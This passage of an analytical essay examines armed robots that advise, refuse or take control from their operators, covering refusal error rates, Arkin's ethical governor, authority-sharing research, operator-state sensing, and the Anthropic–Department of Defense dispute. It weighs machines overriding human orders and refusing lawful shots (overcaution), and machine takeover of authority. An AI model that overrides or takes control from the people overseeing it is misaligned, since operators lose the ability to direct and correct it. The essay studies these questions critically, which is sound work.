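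Operators who see mostly wrong refusals will learn to override them. Suppose operators in the disciplined force override 45 of the 49 wrong refusals, but also 9 of the 18 right ones. The robot then blocks only 4 lawful shots, but it prevents 9 unlawful shots instead of 18.

One remedy is for the robot to refuse only when the violation is unmistakable. It might then refuse 12 of the 20 unlawful orders and only 2 of the 980 lawful ones, so that 86% of its refusals would be right. Operators would have good reason to take these refusals seriously. However, the robot would obey 8 unlawful orders instead of 2, although it could still give a warning in doubtful cases.

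The two kinds of mistake also differ in how much harm they do. A wrong refusal often causes only a few seconds' delay while the operator looks again, but if a convoy is 20 seconds from a bomb, several people may die. If an unlawful order is let through, a prisoner may die. At the original rates, refusal without any override does more good than harm in the disciplined force only if an unlawful shot is, on average, more than 2.7 times as bad as a blocked lawful one (49 divided by 18).

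A robot's refusals are most often right in units where unlawful orders are common, but an operator and a superior in those units are also most likely to agree to override a refusal.

None of these sums apply to the bomb version, where nobody can count a refusal as right or wrong.

### Objections to a robot that refuses

The governor depends on the robot recognising what is in front of it. Arkin, Ulam and Wagner concede that accurate target identification was beyond the state of the art in most situations when they wrote, though they expected machines to outperform people eventually. A robot that only refuses orders has an easier task than one that selects targets, because it needs to recognise only a few signs of protection, such as raised hands or a marked hospital. It also cannot start an attack by mistake. The rule about certainty makes sense for a robot acting alone, but would cause trouble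 if applied to an operator's orders, because the operator may be able to identify someone the robot cannot. The robot should ask or warn when its identification is uncertain, and refuse only when it is certain.

Enemies could exploit a predictable refusal. Fighters who learn that the drone never fires at raised hands could raise their hands, wait for the convoy and then reach for the detonator. Protocol I forbids feigning surrender in order to kill, and the drone could keep watching a man with raised hands and lift its refusal if he moved towards the wire. Waiting endangers nobody aboard the drone, because it is uncrewed, but it could endanger the soldiers in the convoy. Arkin and colleagues argue that a robot never needs to plead self-defence and should value civilian lives above its own survival. Enemies can already exploit the same rules when humans follow them. The cemetery simulation,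 for example, is based on a case in which the US military declined to bomb Taliban fighters at a funeral.

Many rules are also too vague to code. Even the simple rule in the cemetery simulation changed when it was coded. The written rule forbids attacks on cultural property, but the version the computer evaluates forbids attacks on any identified target near cultural property, which is much broader. Somebody also had to decide that a cemetery counts as cultural property and how close is "near". A programmer can make these choices for a hospital with known coordinates. For proportionality, the labels in the five-level table still depend on judgement and only obscure it. This is a good reason to limit refusal to the clearest rules, but not to give it up.

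The firing override may defeat the whole safeguard, because a checkbox will not stop an operator who intends to kill a prisoner. The second code is also weak protection if it belongs to the immediate superior, who may have given the unlawful order. Sending the second request to a legal adviser or an officer in another command would be better. The automatic notice to higher authorities would also be better, provided that they read it. Leaving out the override would remove the problem but make every wrong refusal final. A reasonable compromise is to let people correct the robot's facts quickly, with a recording for later review, but to provide no override for an attack that everyone involved agrees is unlawful.

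### Who sets the limits: Anthropic and the Pentagon

In Arkin's design, the constraints come from treaties and the armed force's own orders. In 2026, the US Department of Defense and the AI company Anthropic disputed whether a manufacturer may add its own limits. The dispute concerned Claude, a large language model that US defence and intelligence agencies had used since 2024 for work such as intelligence analysis and operational planning. Claude is not an armed robot, but one disputed use was in weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention.

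The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) presents documents from both sides of a dispute between Anthropic and the Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War. Anthropic's terms for military users had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025, the department demanded a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two.

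In February, Anthropic's chief executive explained the company's position in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. He argued that the best AI systems were not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and that such weapons also needed oversight that did not exist. He did not rule them out permanently, and said Anthropic had offered to help make the technology more reliable.

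The next day, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the company of seeking "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". In early March, his department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, which excluded it from contracts for national security systems. In a memo, Under Secretary Emil Michael argued that the company's terms restricted the military beyond what the law required, and that it could disable or alter the model during an operation. He also claimed that Anthropic wanted an approval role in operational decisions. He later said that Anthropic's leaders had stated that officials would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits.

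In August, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic, finding that the designation was unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism, though the department remained free to choose another supplier. Undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic could not access, change or shut down a model once the military had deployed it. The company's limits on military use existed only in the contract. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) objected that the court gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier reserves control over lawful military uses.

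In late September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation under a different law. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the majority required no proof of malice and found it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates. At the hearing in May, one judge had pointed out that the AI would be totally different in three months, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

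Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the court would probably agree. Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reported that the administration opposed the request on 18 November. By early December 2026, the court had apparently not ruled on it.

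The two sides were arguing about uses that the law might permit. A drone that refuses to shoot a surrendered man would be compatible with "all lawful uses", because shooting him is unlawful. A manufacturer that programmed the drone to hold fire in the bomb version would come much closer to having the veto Hegseth complained of. Whatever Anthropic proposed, Michael's objection to a phone call applies strongly to an armed robot, because an operator with 90 seconds cannot wait for a company to answer.

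Anthropic's argument about reliability is different because it concerns what the software can do, not which lawful missions deserve support. A manufacturer is often well placed to know how its product fails, and an armed force that learns of these failures before signing a contract can test the claim or buy from someone else. This suggests a way to divide responsibility for robots that refuse orders. The manufacturer would disclose what the system cannot do reliably and could decline to sell it for those tasks. The armed force would write the constraints based on the law that binds it, and its own people would control the overrides.

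An armed force that controls the constraints can switch them off. Each constraint in Arkin's governor has a field that makes it active or inactive for a mission. His design requires permission from two people to change the constraints that encode the laws of war, but both people could belong to the same command.

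## Taking control away from the operator

A drone that refuses to fire at a man who has surrendered disobeys one order but still follows the others. In a takeover, the robot goes further by taking authority from the operator and acting on its own decision.

A robot can take over to withhold force or to use it. Suppose the operator launches a guided missile at the man with the shovel, who raises his hands while the missile is in the air. The drone can no longer refuse the order, but it could take over to withhold force by steering the missile into an empty field. If the drone instead launched the missile because the operator had stopped responding, it would be taking over to use force. Nobody can reverse a mistaken killing, but after a mistaken diversion a person can order another shot, though perhaps too late to protect the convoy.

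### Authority as a set of rights

Researchers at ONERA, the French aerospace laboratory, studied takeover as an engineering problem before applying the work to ethics. *Authority management in human-robot systems* (Mercier, Tessier and Dehais, 2010) describes a program inside the robot that keeps track of who controls what. The program treats everything a plan depends on as a resource, whether physical, such as the battery or the steering, or abstract, such as a task, a goal or a safety limit. It links each resource to the others it depends on. To reach a given point, for example, a ground robot needs energy, knowledge of its position, the steering and a safe distance from obstacles. If one of these is lost, the program can trace which goals depend on it.

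For each resource, the operator or the robot can hold up to three rights against the other:

- Access: the holder can use the resource to reach a goal.
- Preemptability: the holder can take the resource from the other party whenever it needs to.
- Control guarantee: once the holder has the resource, the other party cannot take it away.

A party gains these rights in this order, and the other party loses something with each gain. If the robot obtains a control guarantee over the steering, the operator loses the right to take it back. A designer therefore has to decide, for every resource, whether the operator can end a takeover.

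The program looks for two kinds of conflict. In one, a task is using a resource that no longer exists, as when the battery fails. In the other, two users claim a resource that only one can use at a time. The program first searches for a new plan that leaves everyone's rights unchanged. If it finds none, it searches again, this time allowing transfers of authority. If that also fails, it gives up one or more goals.

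Mercier and colleagues illustrate this with an operator who takes the joystick and drives the robot too close to an obstacle. The safe distance no longer exists, so the robot temporarily gains the right to take over the steering and moves away.

A programmer could treat a clear legal rule in the same way. "The target has not surrendered" could be one of the resources required for a shot. When the man raises his hands, that resource disappears and the program detects a conflict. In the bomb version of the roadside case, however, the child's survival and the soldiers' survival would both be goals, and there may be no plan that achieves both. The program would then have to choose which goal to give up, and that choice is the ethical conflict that the operator faced.

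### The battery alarm that operators missed

The same researchers studied what happens when a robot changes its plan and the operator doesn't notice. At ISAE, an aerospace engineering school in Toulouse, participants drove a ground robot by remote control to identify a target. The experimenters simulated a battery failure, and the robot began to return to base. On the screen, the battery icon changed from green to orange, the mode display blinked from "manual" to "supervised", and the words "return to base" came up in green. The operator and the robot were now steering towards different places.

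Ten of the 14 participants carried on with the target and never understood what was happening. The other four took between 6 and 35 seconds to understand. An eye tracker showed that seven of the ten had looked at one or more of the signs, so a robot cannot assume that an operator who has looked at an alarm has understood it. The four who understood were the only participants who had looked at both the battery icon and at least one other sign. A robot could use that combination as a test of understanding, but the pattern comes from 14 people and would need to be checked on others.

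Tessier and Dehais (2012), in *Authority Management and Conflict Solving in Human-Machine Systems*, explain the result by attentional tunnelling, in which people concentrate so hard on one task that they miss anything that might call it into question. Since another alarm would only add to the information they were missing, the researchers took information away. In a second experiment with 12 participants, the message "Battery failure, robot returning to base" replaced the operator's video for four seconds. Ten participants gave control back at once. The other two said they had understood the message but thought they had time before the battery ran out. Tessier and Dehais give different totals, 9 of 13 for the first experiment and 9 of 11 for the second, apparently because they left out one participant from each.

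Replacing the video with a text message for four seconds was enough to make most operators hand over control willingly, which is better than forcing them. The experiment does not show whether removing the video was necessary, because no group saw the message alongside the video. The two participants who carried on had noticed the alarm but disagreed with the robot about how much time was left, and they may have been right. A robot that took over whenever an operator failed to comply would treat operators who disagreed with it as if they were incapacitated.

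Blanking the video would be more dangerous above the country road, because in four seconds the child could walk away from the man, or the man could raise his hands, and the operator would not see it.

### Reading the operator's condition

Gros and colleagues suggest that a robot could take authority if it detects that the operator is no longer fit for the mission. It would have to infer the operator's mental state from physical signs. During attentional tunnelling, for example, an operator makes fewer rapid eye movements, looks at one spot for longer, looks at fewer parts of the screen, and has a faster heartbeat.

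*Towards human operator 'state' assessment* (Pizziol, Dehais and Tessier, 2011) combines gaze position and heart rate using fuzzy rules, which allow a statement such as "the operator is focused" to be partly true. Tessier and Dehais explain that the program scores focus from how long the operator watches the video, how many areas of the screen they look at and how often they switch between them, and scores cardiac stress from heart rate and its variation. It then combines the two into a score for tunnelling and displays it as green, yellow or red.

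Tessier and Dehais show the results for two participants. One never understood the battery conflict, and the alert stayed red until the end. The other understood it, and the alert then fell to yellow in about five seconds and to green in about five more. The researchers note that the alert matched their observations in both cases. But the second participant's alert was also red until the conflict ended, so a robot that took over whenever the alert was red would have removed an operator who was about to notice the problem unaided. Two participants are also far too few to establish an error rate.

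More recent research uses a wider range of signals. Researchers have estimated fatigue accurately in laboratories by combining measurements of the brain, heart and eyes, but control rooms are less orderly, and operators may not want to wear the sensors. *Facial Movement Dynamics Reveal Workload During Complex Multitasking* (2026) investigates whether a camera could be used to estimate workload by tracking facial movements. It examines whether these movements can be used to classify workload across different people as well as within one person. An armed force would need both, since crews change and the system would often have to assess operators for whom it had no earlier data.

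*Mapping Multimodal Pilot Stress and Fatigue During Flight Sessions* (Chowdhury, Vhaduri and colleagues, 2026) recorded student pilots' heart rate, skin temperature, movement and electrodermal activity (a measure of sweating) during real training flights. Skin temperature and electrodermal activity rose steadily across flights, and the students reported more exhaustion after flying than before. A commander could use such trends to plan shorter shifts, but they are not enough to justify taking control from a particular operator at a particular moment. That requires much stronger evidence, including how often the system mistakes a fit person for an unfit one.

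Even a perfect measurement of the operator's condition would not show that the operator's decision was wrong. An operator can give a lawful order while exhausted or order a murder while well rested. Most people would also expect a conscientious operator's heart to race with 90 seconds to decide whether a child will die.

### Judging the act instead of the person

A robot could instead take over because of what the operator does. Gros and colleagues planned simulated rock-throwing and bomb-planting scenarios in which they expected the robot to detect the operator's immoral behaviour, take authority and act morally. Their software could not yet observe the operator, so they were rating possible actions in advance for the robot to use. Their 2012 paper reports no results.

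The ratings would have made the test much narrower. If a person has already labelled "shoot the rock thrower" as unacceptable, the robot only has to match the operator's order to the label, not recognise misconduct. The simulation could still have shown how people react when a robot takes control from them, which Mercier and colleagues list among the unsolved problems of takeover.

It is also unclear why the robot should take over in the rock-throwing scenario. Refusing to fire would prevent the unlawful shot and leave the operator in charge of everything else. Taking over would achieve more only if the right response includes an action that the operator won't order, such as backing away from the crowd.

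*Technical challenges in machine ethics* (Weng, 2017), an interview with Arkin, describes a gentler intervention that his team has tried in health care. A robot sits with a patient who has Parkinson's disease and their carer. Parkinson's can stiffen the face, so the carer may misread the patient's feelings, which may harm their relationship. The robot follows rules drawn from guides to occupational therapy and steps in when, for example, the two start to yell or one begins to leave the room. Arkin said the hard part was recognising when somebody was losing their dignity. A microphone can detect yelling, but quiet humiliation is harder to detect and may do more harm. An armed robot would have a similar difficulty with an operator who broke the law without doing anything that looked unusual, for instance by describing a farmer as a bomber.

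### The drone that has to crash

The ETHICAA team describe a case in which the operator has broken no rule but has a strong personal interest in the outcome. In the example from Belloni and colleagues, a failing drone must crash, and it can reach only a small village or an outpost where the operator's relatives are. The operator can choose the crash site, leave the choice to the drone, or overrule the drone's choice. The drone may not know about the relatives. The team ask whether the drone may take authority from the operator, and whether it should explain the conflict and negotiate.

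The best argument for takeover is the ordinary rule about conflicts of interest, but that rule supports a machine takeover only if no other person is available. A judge may not hear a case about her own brother, because the relationship could distort her judgement and the other side would have no reason to trust even a fair verdict. The court gives the case to another judge, and the equivalent here is to give the decision to a second operator.

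The operator's interest also does not show which choice is wrong. Suppose there are three people at the outpost and 200 in the village. An operator who sacrifices the outpost has acted against their own family, and there is no reason for the drone to interfere. An operator who sacrifices the village has probably made a terrible decision because of the 200 people there, and it would be just as bad if the operator had no relatives at the outpost. If the two places hold similar numbers of people, family loyalty may well explain the choice, but there is no better choice for the drone to make instead.

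Many operators also have a personal interest in what happens. The operator of the drone above the country road may have friends in the convoy. If a personal interest were enough reason for the drone to take over, it would have to take control from a large share of the people best placed to understand the mission.

An operator's personal interest is therefore a good reason to have someone else check the decision, but a weak reason to let a machine make it. If no second operator will be on duty, a commander could decide before take-off that the drone should crash where the fewest people are if it fails. The commander would not know whose relatives might be below, so the drone would be carrying out an impartial human decision.

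### The F-16's automatic recovery

Fighter pilots already accept one kind of takeover. In 2014 the US Air Force began equipping its F-16s with an automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS). The system compares the jet's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If the pilot has not reacted by the last moment at which the jet can still avoid the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls the nose up. The pilot can override the system during the manoeuvre, and it returns control once the jet is clear of the terrain.

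During a training flight in 2016, a student pilot fainted in a turn of more than 8 g, and the system pulled his diving jet up before it hit the ground. The Air Force and the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, credit the system with saving more than ten pilots. That count does not include the times the system may have interrupted a pilot who was in full control, but its designers ranked "do not impede" the pilot above avoiding collisions, and "do no harm" above both.

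Auto GCAS acts on the aircraft's path and does not measure the pilot's pulse or gaze, so it works the same way whether the pilot has fainted, lost track of the horizon or become absorbed in a target. It also triggers so late that a pilot who meant to pull up would almost always have done so already, which helps to distinguish incapacity from intention.

The case is easy mainly because the pilot and the designers want the same thing. Hardly any pilot intends to fly into a hillside, and one who wakes up at a safe height will be grateful. The computer needs only a map and some physics to tell success from failure. An operator who orders a drone to shoot a prisoner does not share the designers' goal and will resent its intervention. In the bomb version, careful people disagree about the goal, so there is no agreed outcome for the drone to avoid.

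### The argument for takeover

The case for letting an armed robot take over has four premises:

1. The robot can reliably detect that the operator is unable to decide or is about to do something clearly wrong.
2. No other human can step in before serious harm occurs.
3. The robot has a safe default action.
4. Authority returns to a human afterwards.

If all of these conditions hold, a short takeover should prevent harm without permanently reducing human control. Auto GCAS meets them well. They are harder to meet in the version of the roadside case where the operator stops responding.

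The robot can easily detect that no messages are arriving over the link, but it cannot tell from the silence whether the operator is unable to respond or has decided to hold fire, because there is no button for deciding against a strike. After a few seconds, the robot could request a simple acknowledgement. If none comes, it can conclude that it has no working contact with the operator, but it cannot determine why.

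The second premise is often false, because another human may be within reach. A second operator could take the controls, or the drone might still be able to radio the convoy's commander. This call would be a small takeover, since the operator did not order it, but it would pass the decision to someone who can stop the trucks.

That call is also the best candidate for a safe default. The drone can warn the convoy, keep its camera on the man and stay where it is. This still carries risk, since a convoy that stops may be easier to ambush, and the warning may arrive too late. But the warning kills nobody and gives people more choices. There is little reason to hold the warning back until the last moment, as Auto GCAS does with its manoeuvre, because a false alarm would delay the convoy by only a few minutes.

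Firing is an unsafe default. If the drone's sensors cannot establish whether the man is a farmer, the rule about doubt forbids the shot. If they detect the shell and the wire, the shot may be lawful, but it would probably kill the child, and the operator's silence does not authorize the drone to decide whether to fire anyway.

The fourth premise fails for the same action. A second operator who takes over after a radio call can cancel the warning and let the convoy continue. After a strike, the operator regains control of the drone but can no longer decide whether to strike.

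The case for a takeover to use force is strongest when no child is present. For example, a man is alone at the roadside and clearly wiring a bomb, the radio has failed, and four soldiers will die if the drone holds fire, as it would by default. A strike would be lawful if the drone has identified the man correctly. A commander can order the drone to fire in such a case before take-off, with limits on the place and the kind of target. The drone would then be carrying out an order, as the Goalkeeper gun does when its crew lets it fire at incoming missiles. If nobody gave that order, a drone that fired would be assuming a permission that its commanders could have given but did not.

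Enemies will also study what the drone does by default when its link breaks. If it might fire, an enemy could jam the link to provoke a strike on a crowded road, then film the result. If it always flew home, an enemy could jam the link to send it away before an ambush. A drone that stays, watches and warns the convoy gives an enemy less to gain from jamming.

### Petrov's decision

On 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, was on duty at an early-warning centre near Moscow when its computers reported the launch of an American nuclear missile, followed by four more. He told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and he doubted the new satellite system. The satellites had in fact detected sunlight reflected from high clouds.

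The Petrov case counts heavily against the premise about reliable detection. A machine would have classified Petrov as a failing operator, because he was under extreme stress and was not following the procedure for an alarm that the computers rated as highly reliable. A system that took over from unresponsive operators might have passed the warning up the chain of command after Petrov had correctly rejected it. He could reject it because he knew something about nuclear strategy that the software did not take into account.

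Petrov could not launch missiles himself, though. His job was to report warnings to his superiors, who might also have doubted this one. His decision therefore does not prove the common claim that one man prevented a nuclear war. He later admitted that he had not been sure, and people remember him partly because he guessed correctly, whereas the crew of the Vincennes rejected a correct reading.

Petrov had to judge whether the missiles existed, not resolve an ethical conflict like the one in the bomb version. His position was closer to that of an operator who cannot tell a bomber from a farmer. His case is a strong argument against letting a machine use or initiate force when a human has not confirmed its reading. It is a much weaker argument against a drone that diverts a missile from a man with his hands up, because a false reading there would stop an attack rather than start one.

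## Who is responsible after the robot has advised, refused or taken over

Suppose the operator orders a shot at the man, but the drone above the country road diverts the missile because its software classifies him as surrendering. He is only waving to a lookout, and a minute later his bomb kills four soldiers in the convoy. Earlier, a programmer had decided what counts as raised hands, and a commander had sent out a drone with this program. All of these steps contributed to the deaths, but that alone does not make anyone guilty.

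Gros and colleagues separate causal responsibility from moral responsibility. A faulty toaster that starts a house fire is causally responsible for the fire, and a drone is causally responsible for the shots it fires or prevents. A soldier who willingly shoots an innocent person is also morally responsible, because he made the decision himself and others can judge him by his purpose. Legal responsibility depends on whom a court can convict or order to pay, and it does not always match moral responsibility. For example, an employer may have to pay for an accident caused by an employee's careless driving, even if the employer did nothing wrong.

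In a book chapter on military teams of humans and AI, Kate Devitt of the University of Queensland sets conditions for fairly blaming a person for harm. The person's act must be a significant cause of the harm, and it must be faulty. An act is faulty if the person intended the harm, foresaw it and did nothing to prevent it (recklessness), or never considered a harm that was probable (negligence). The person must also have known the situation, been able to act and been free to decide. People who were misinformed are not to blame unless they kept themselves from learning the facts.

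### Who could answer for five outcomes

The table applies these conditions to five outcomes at the roadside. The rule author is whoever wrote the robot's constraints or translated them into code.

| Outcome | Operator | Commander | Rule author | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good advice ignored: the screen warns that the man has raised his hands, and the operator shoots him | For an unlawful killing | For doing nothing about warnings the operator had ignored before | Rarely | For false alarms that taught operators to ignore the screen |
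| Bad advice followed: the software labels a shovel as a shell, and the operator kills a farmer | If there was time to check the picture | For using the software in conditions where nobody had tested it | For letting a label settle a doubt | For hiding known errors |
| Wrong refusal: the drone mistakes a wave for surrender, and four soldiers die | Not for the refusal | For relying on the drone alone to protect the convoy | For too broad a rule | For faulty recognition |
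| Refusal overridden: two people order the drone to shoot a surrendered man | For an unlawful killing | For the same killing, if the commander gave the second code | For making the override too easy | Rarely |
| Harmful takeover: the link drops, and the drone kills a farmer | Only if the operator's neglect caused the takeover | For allowing takeover on that mission | For choosing to fire as the default | For faulty detection |

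The state is answerable for all of these people. Article 91 of Additional Protocol I makes it responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces and, if the case demands, liable to pay compensation for violations. A state could hardly escape this responsibility by arguing that a robot fired, since its own soldiers sent the robot out. If the robot wrongly refuses to strike, the refusal breaches no duty under the laws of war, because they did not require the strike, but the state still owes the soldiers' families an explanation.

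The man who planted the bomb bears most of the blame for those four deaths. Perhaps nobody on the operator's side is at fault. A force might choose the best software available, accept that it will wrongly refuse some shots because it also stops unlawful ones, and still lose a convoy.

Rejecting the robot's advice is not in itself a fault either. In the bomb version of the roadside case, an operator who fires after the robot recommends holding fire has to answer for that choice and the reasons behind it.

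Responsibility for bad advice is harder to assign because so many people are involved. In *Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)*, Miller (2025) describes a very similar scene. A soldier reports a man digging, a drone sends back close-up video, analysts conclude that he is laying a bomb, the commander gives the order and the operator fires. Miller holds each of them responsible for their own act and, jointly with the others, for the man's death. The force's own rules might still make only the commander answerable. But if software does the analysts' work, nobody in the crew has made the identification, and Miller denies that software can bear moral responsibility. The commander and operator then have to answer for relying on it.

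### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias gave the "responsibility gap" its name in 2004, and Robert Sparrow soon built a related argument against fully autonomous weapons. Arkin and colleagues discuss both writers, and Gros and colleagues discuss Sparrow. Taken together, Matthias and Sparrow's argument has four premises:

1. Armed forces may use a weapon only if someone can justly answer for a war crime it brings about.
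2. It is unjust to hold people responsible for what a machine does if they did not have enough control over it.
3. Nobody has enough control over a machine whose behaviour they cannot predict, and the operator of a machine that learns cannot predict its behaviour.
4. The machine cannot answer for the crime either, because it cannot suffer, so nobody can punish it.

Armed forces therefore must not use such machines as weapons. Sparrow accepts that commanders could take the blame, but thinks this would be unjust to them and to the victims.

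The argument applies most directly when the robot takes over and uses force. When it only advises, a human still decides whether to fire, but a smaller responsibility gap can arise if the operator reasonably trusted the software's label and nobody could have foreseen that it would be wrong.

Arkin and colleagues reply to the third premise with a design in which the ethical rules are explicit statements that people can read and correct. The system makes no learned changes to these rules during a mission, and the operator is told of any change before take-off. They also want people to accept responsibility openly: commanders for authorising a mission, anyone who overrides a refusal for that shot, and those who write the rules of engagement or turn them into code for their work. Arkin and colleagues add that cruise missiles already use lethal force with some autonomy, and few people consider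 them unethical for that reason. They admit that it would be naive to expect the responsibility advisor to solve every problem.

Readable rules make only part of the system predictable. A rule against shooting people with raised hands is easy to inspect, but the software that recognises raised hands has usually learned from thousands of pictures, and nobody can predict by inspecting it which pictures it will misclassify.

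Open acceptance has a different weakness, which is that an operator can tick every box without understanding the obligations. Suppose an operator accepts nine obligations in 40 seconds. One of them requires the robot to attack anyone burying a metal object beside a convoy's route, and that afternoon the robot kills a farmer laying a pipe. If the operator had an hour to read and chose to skim, it is fair to blame them for negligence. If the commander allowed only two minutes, or the wording would not have made any operator think of a farmer, the operator had no real chance to judge what they were accepting. They were also not very free to decline if doing so would have ended their career.

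The signature shows who agreed to be held responsible, but it gives that person no extra control over the robot, so it does not meet the second premise. A better procedure would let operators sign only if they can correctly predict what the robot will do in a few sample cases, including one with a pipe.

Miller argues that there is no moral gap. Politicians and commanders who deploy a weapon they know, or should know, is unpredictable are morally responsible for the harm it causes, and designers, manufacturers and operators who knew share that responsibility. He accepts that there may still be a legal gap, but thinks institutions can close it by designing roles that carry specific duties. For example, a force could make one officer answerable for every identification its software makes.

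This is a good answer to the claim that nobody is responsible, though it changes what people are responsible for. The officer who approved unpredictable software took a risk with the farmer's life but did not decide to kill him. Recklessness may be the most serious charge the facts support, and the farmer's family may feel that it fails to describe what happened.

In *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI* (Ethics & International Affairs, 2026), Elke Schwarz argues that years of scholarship have not closed the responsibility gap. She thinks the debate concentrates on whether systems comply with the law, while responsibility is a relation between people, in which those who use force must answer to those it affects. Naming a responsible officer may therefore not be enough. The farmer's family would want that officer to explain the decision to them, and it would be a poor explanation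 to say that the software had passed its tests.

### A contract between operator and robot

Gros and colleagues assign responsibility according to who has authority. While the operator has it, they treat the robot as a tool and hold the operator responsible for any accident. This is vicarious liability, in which one party answers for what another does on its behalf. It quickly identifies a responsible person, which helps when victims need compensation, but it is a poor basis for criminal guilt because it requires no fault.

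For the periods when the robot has authority, they propose a contract based on the laws of war and the rules of engagement. It has three main parts:

- The operator and the robot each monitor the other, and either may take authority if this can prevent a breach.
- A party that breaks the contract loses authority and is morally responsible for any accident that results.
- A party that detects a likely accident, such as the other aiming at a civilian, and does nothing to prevent it is as responsible as the party that causes it.

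The last part is reasonable for the operator, whose job includes watching the robot. But the operator needs a real chance to step in. Miller describes an automatic weapon facing a single fast attacker close to civilians. The operator could press the override button, but would have no time to make an informed judgement about whether to do so. Here Miller places responsibility on the commanders who jointly decided to deploy the weapon.

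The clause's meaning for the robot is much less clear. Suppose the drone does nothing after detecting that the operator is aiming at a farmer. Gros and colleagues accept that no existing robot meets the requirements for moral responsibility. They suggest that people who consider a robot responsible for unlawful acts should replace the part of its program or hardware that caused the behaviour, while courts judge the operator. They see punishment as a way to change or compensate for bad behaviour, and point out that it isn't sensible to beat a car for breaking down.

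Repairing a drone can prevent future deaths better than punishing a person, because a prison sentence changes at most one person, while a software update can correct every drone in the fleet overnight. But punishment also expresses condemnation and shows the victims that the wrong matters, and repair does neither. Repair also leaves open why the drone did nothing. Its sensors may have missed the farmer, nobody may have written a rule for the situation, or a commander may have switched the rule off, and each of these causes can be traced to a person.

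The clause is therefore more useful as a requirement for designers than as a theory of guilt. A robot that detects a likely breach must act, and if it doesn't, investigators must find out which human decision explains the failure. "As responsible as" should not mean that the robot and the operator split the blame. Two people who push a third off a roof are each fully to blame for his death, and an operator who aims at a farmer is no less guilty because the drone failed to interfere.

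The contract works best for clear violations. In the bomb version, the child could die even if the operator and the robot respected every clause, so the contract would not determine who is responsible for the choice.

### Command responsibility and the logged warning

Under Article 86 of Additional Protocol I, superiors may bear criminal or disciplinary responsibility for a subordinate's breach if they did not take all feasible measures to stop or punish it, and either knew of it or had "information which should have enabled them to conclude" that it was happening or about to happen. The statute of the International Criminal Court also covers military commanders who should have known of their subordinates' crimes.

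Devitt cites a legal argument that commanders must therefore keep enough control over autonomous weapons to prevent and suppress violations. They have to understand what a weapon can and cannot do, and limit where and when it operates. But the doctrine fits a robot awkwardly because it concerns a subordinate who commits a breach, and a drone that misidentifies a shovel is not such a subordinate. In that case, it is easier to judge the commander's own decision to send the drone.

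The doctrine applies much better to an operator who ignores warnings. Suppose a drone's log records eight warnings about surrendering people in one month, and the operator fired after six of them. A commander who read the log and left the operator on duty would find it hard to plead ignorance. If nobody had read the log, lawyers could argue about whether the commander "had" the information, but a commander who chose not to look would be in a weak position.

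A logged warning can also be evidence against the operator. In the surrender version, a record might show that the words "hands raised" appeared four seconds before the shot and that the operator acknowledged them. Such a record would make it much harder for the operator to claim a mistake about the facts. The same kind of log could protect an operator who killed a farmer after the software had reported a shell and the video seemed to show one.

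Courts should not assume that an operator understood a warning because it was on the screen. The battery experiment in Toulouse showed that people can look at an alarm without taking it in. Ignoring a warning is also less reckless than it looks if most of the system's warnings are false. In the bomb version, a logged warning that a strike is "disproportionate" reflects the programmer's scale for weighing lives, so a court should not treat it as proof that the operator knew the strike was unlawful. Operators who expect courts to treat it that way may obey the robot to protect themselves.

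Logs may also contain more information about the operator than about the software. Devitt examines the marketing of a military AI platform from the US company Palantir. The company promises a secure digital record of what operators and AI do, but the public material does not explain how users can verify the language model's output. Such a record could prove that an operator approved a strike, but not whether the operator could check the AI's advice.

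### Moral crumple zones

Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where a human operator takes the blame for a failure they only partly controlled. This protects the company or institution behind the machine, much as a car's crumple zone protects the passengers by absorbing the force of a crash.

Devitt's main example is the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Arizona in 2018. The software kept changing its classification of her. It classified her as a bicycle 2.6 seconds before impact and as "other" at 1.5 seconds, and it sounded an alert only at 0.2 seconds. The test driver, who had been on her phone, grabbed the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact.

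Only the driver faced criminal liability. She was at fault, since she could have seen Herzberg if she had been watching the road. But Uber had reduced the crew of each car from two people to one the year before, and had made the safety system less sensitive because drivers found it distracting. Researchers have known since studies of wartime radar operators that people's attention fades when they monitor a machine and rarely have to intervene.

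Devitt's military example is the 2015 US air attack on the Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, which killed 42 people. Twelve of the 16 personnel involved received punishments such as removal from command, reprimands and retraining. MSF asked who in the chain of command was ultimately responsible and never received an answer. Elish's term "moral crumple zone" fits the case only in part, because those punished included a general. But the case shows that an inquiry can lead to individuals being disciplined without explaining how the system around them failed.

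Machine assistance could easily shift blame from the people who developed an armed robot and wrote its rules to its operator. An operator who has accepted every obligation, acknowledged every warning and held an override button for half a second looks responsible on paper for whatever happens, while the developer and the rule author leave no similar record.

### Moral injury

Moral injury is the lasting distress of soldiers who feel that their work has made them act against their own ethics. Devitt expects AI to contribute to it because others may blame operators for a failure of the whole system, and because hours of detailed surveillance may make operators feel close to the people they are about to kill. Devitt also worries about moral disengagement, in which operators feel too little responsibility. In *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility*, cadets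 reported feeling less responsible when they worked with an AI.

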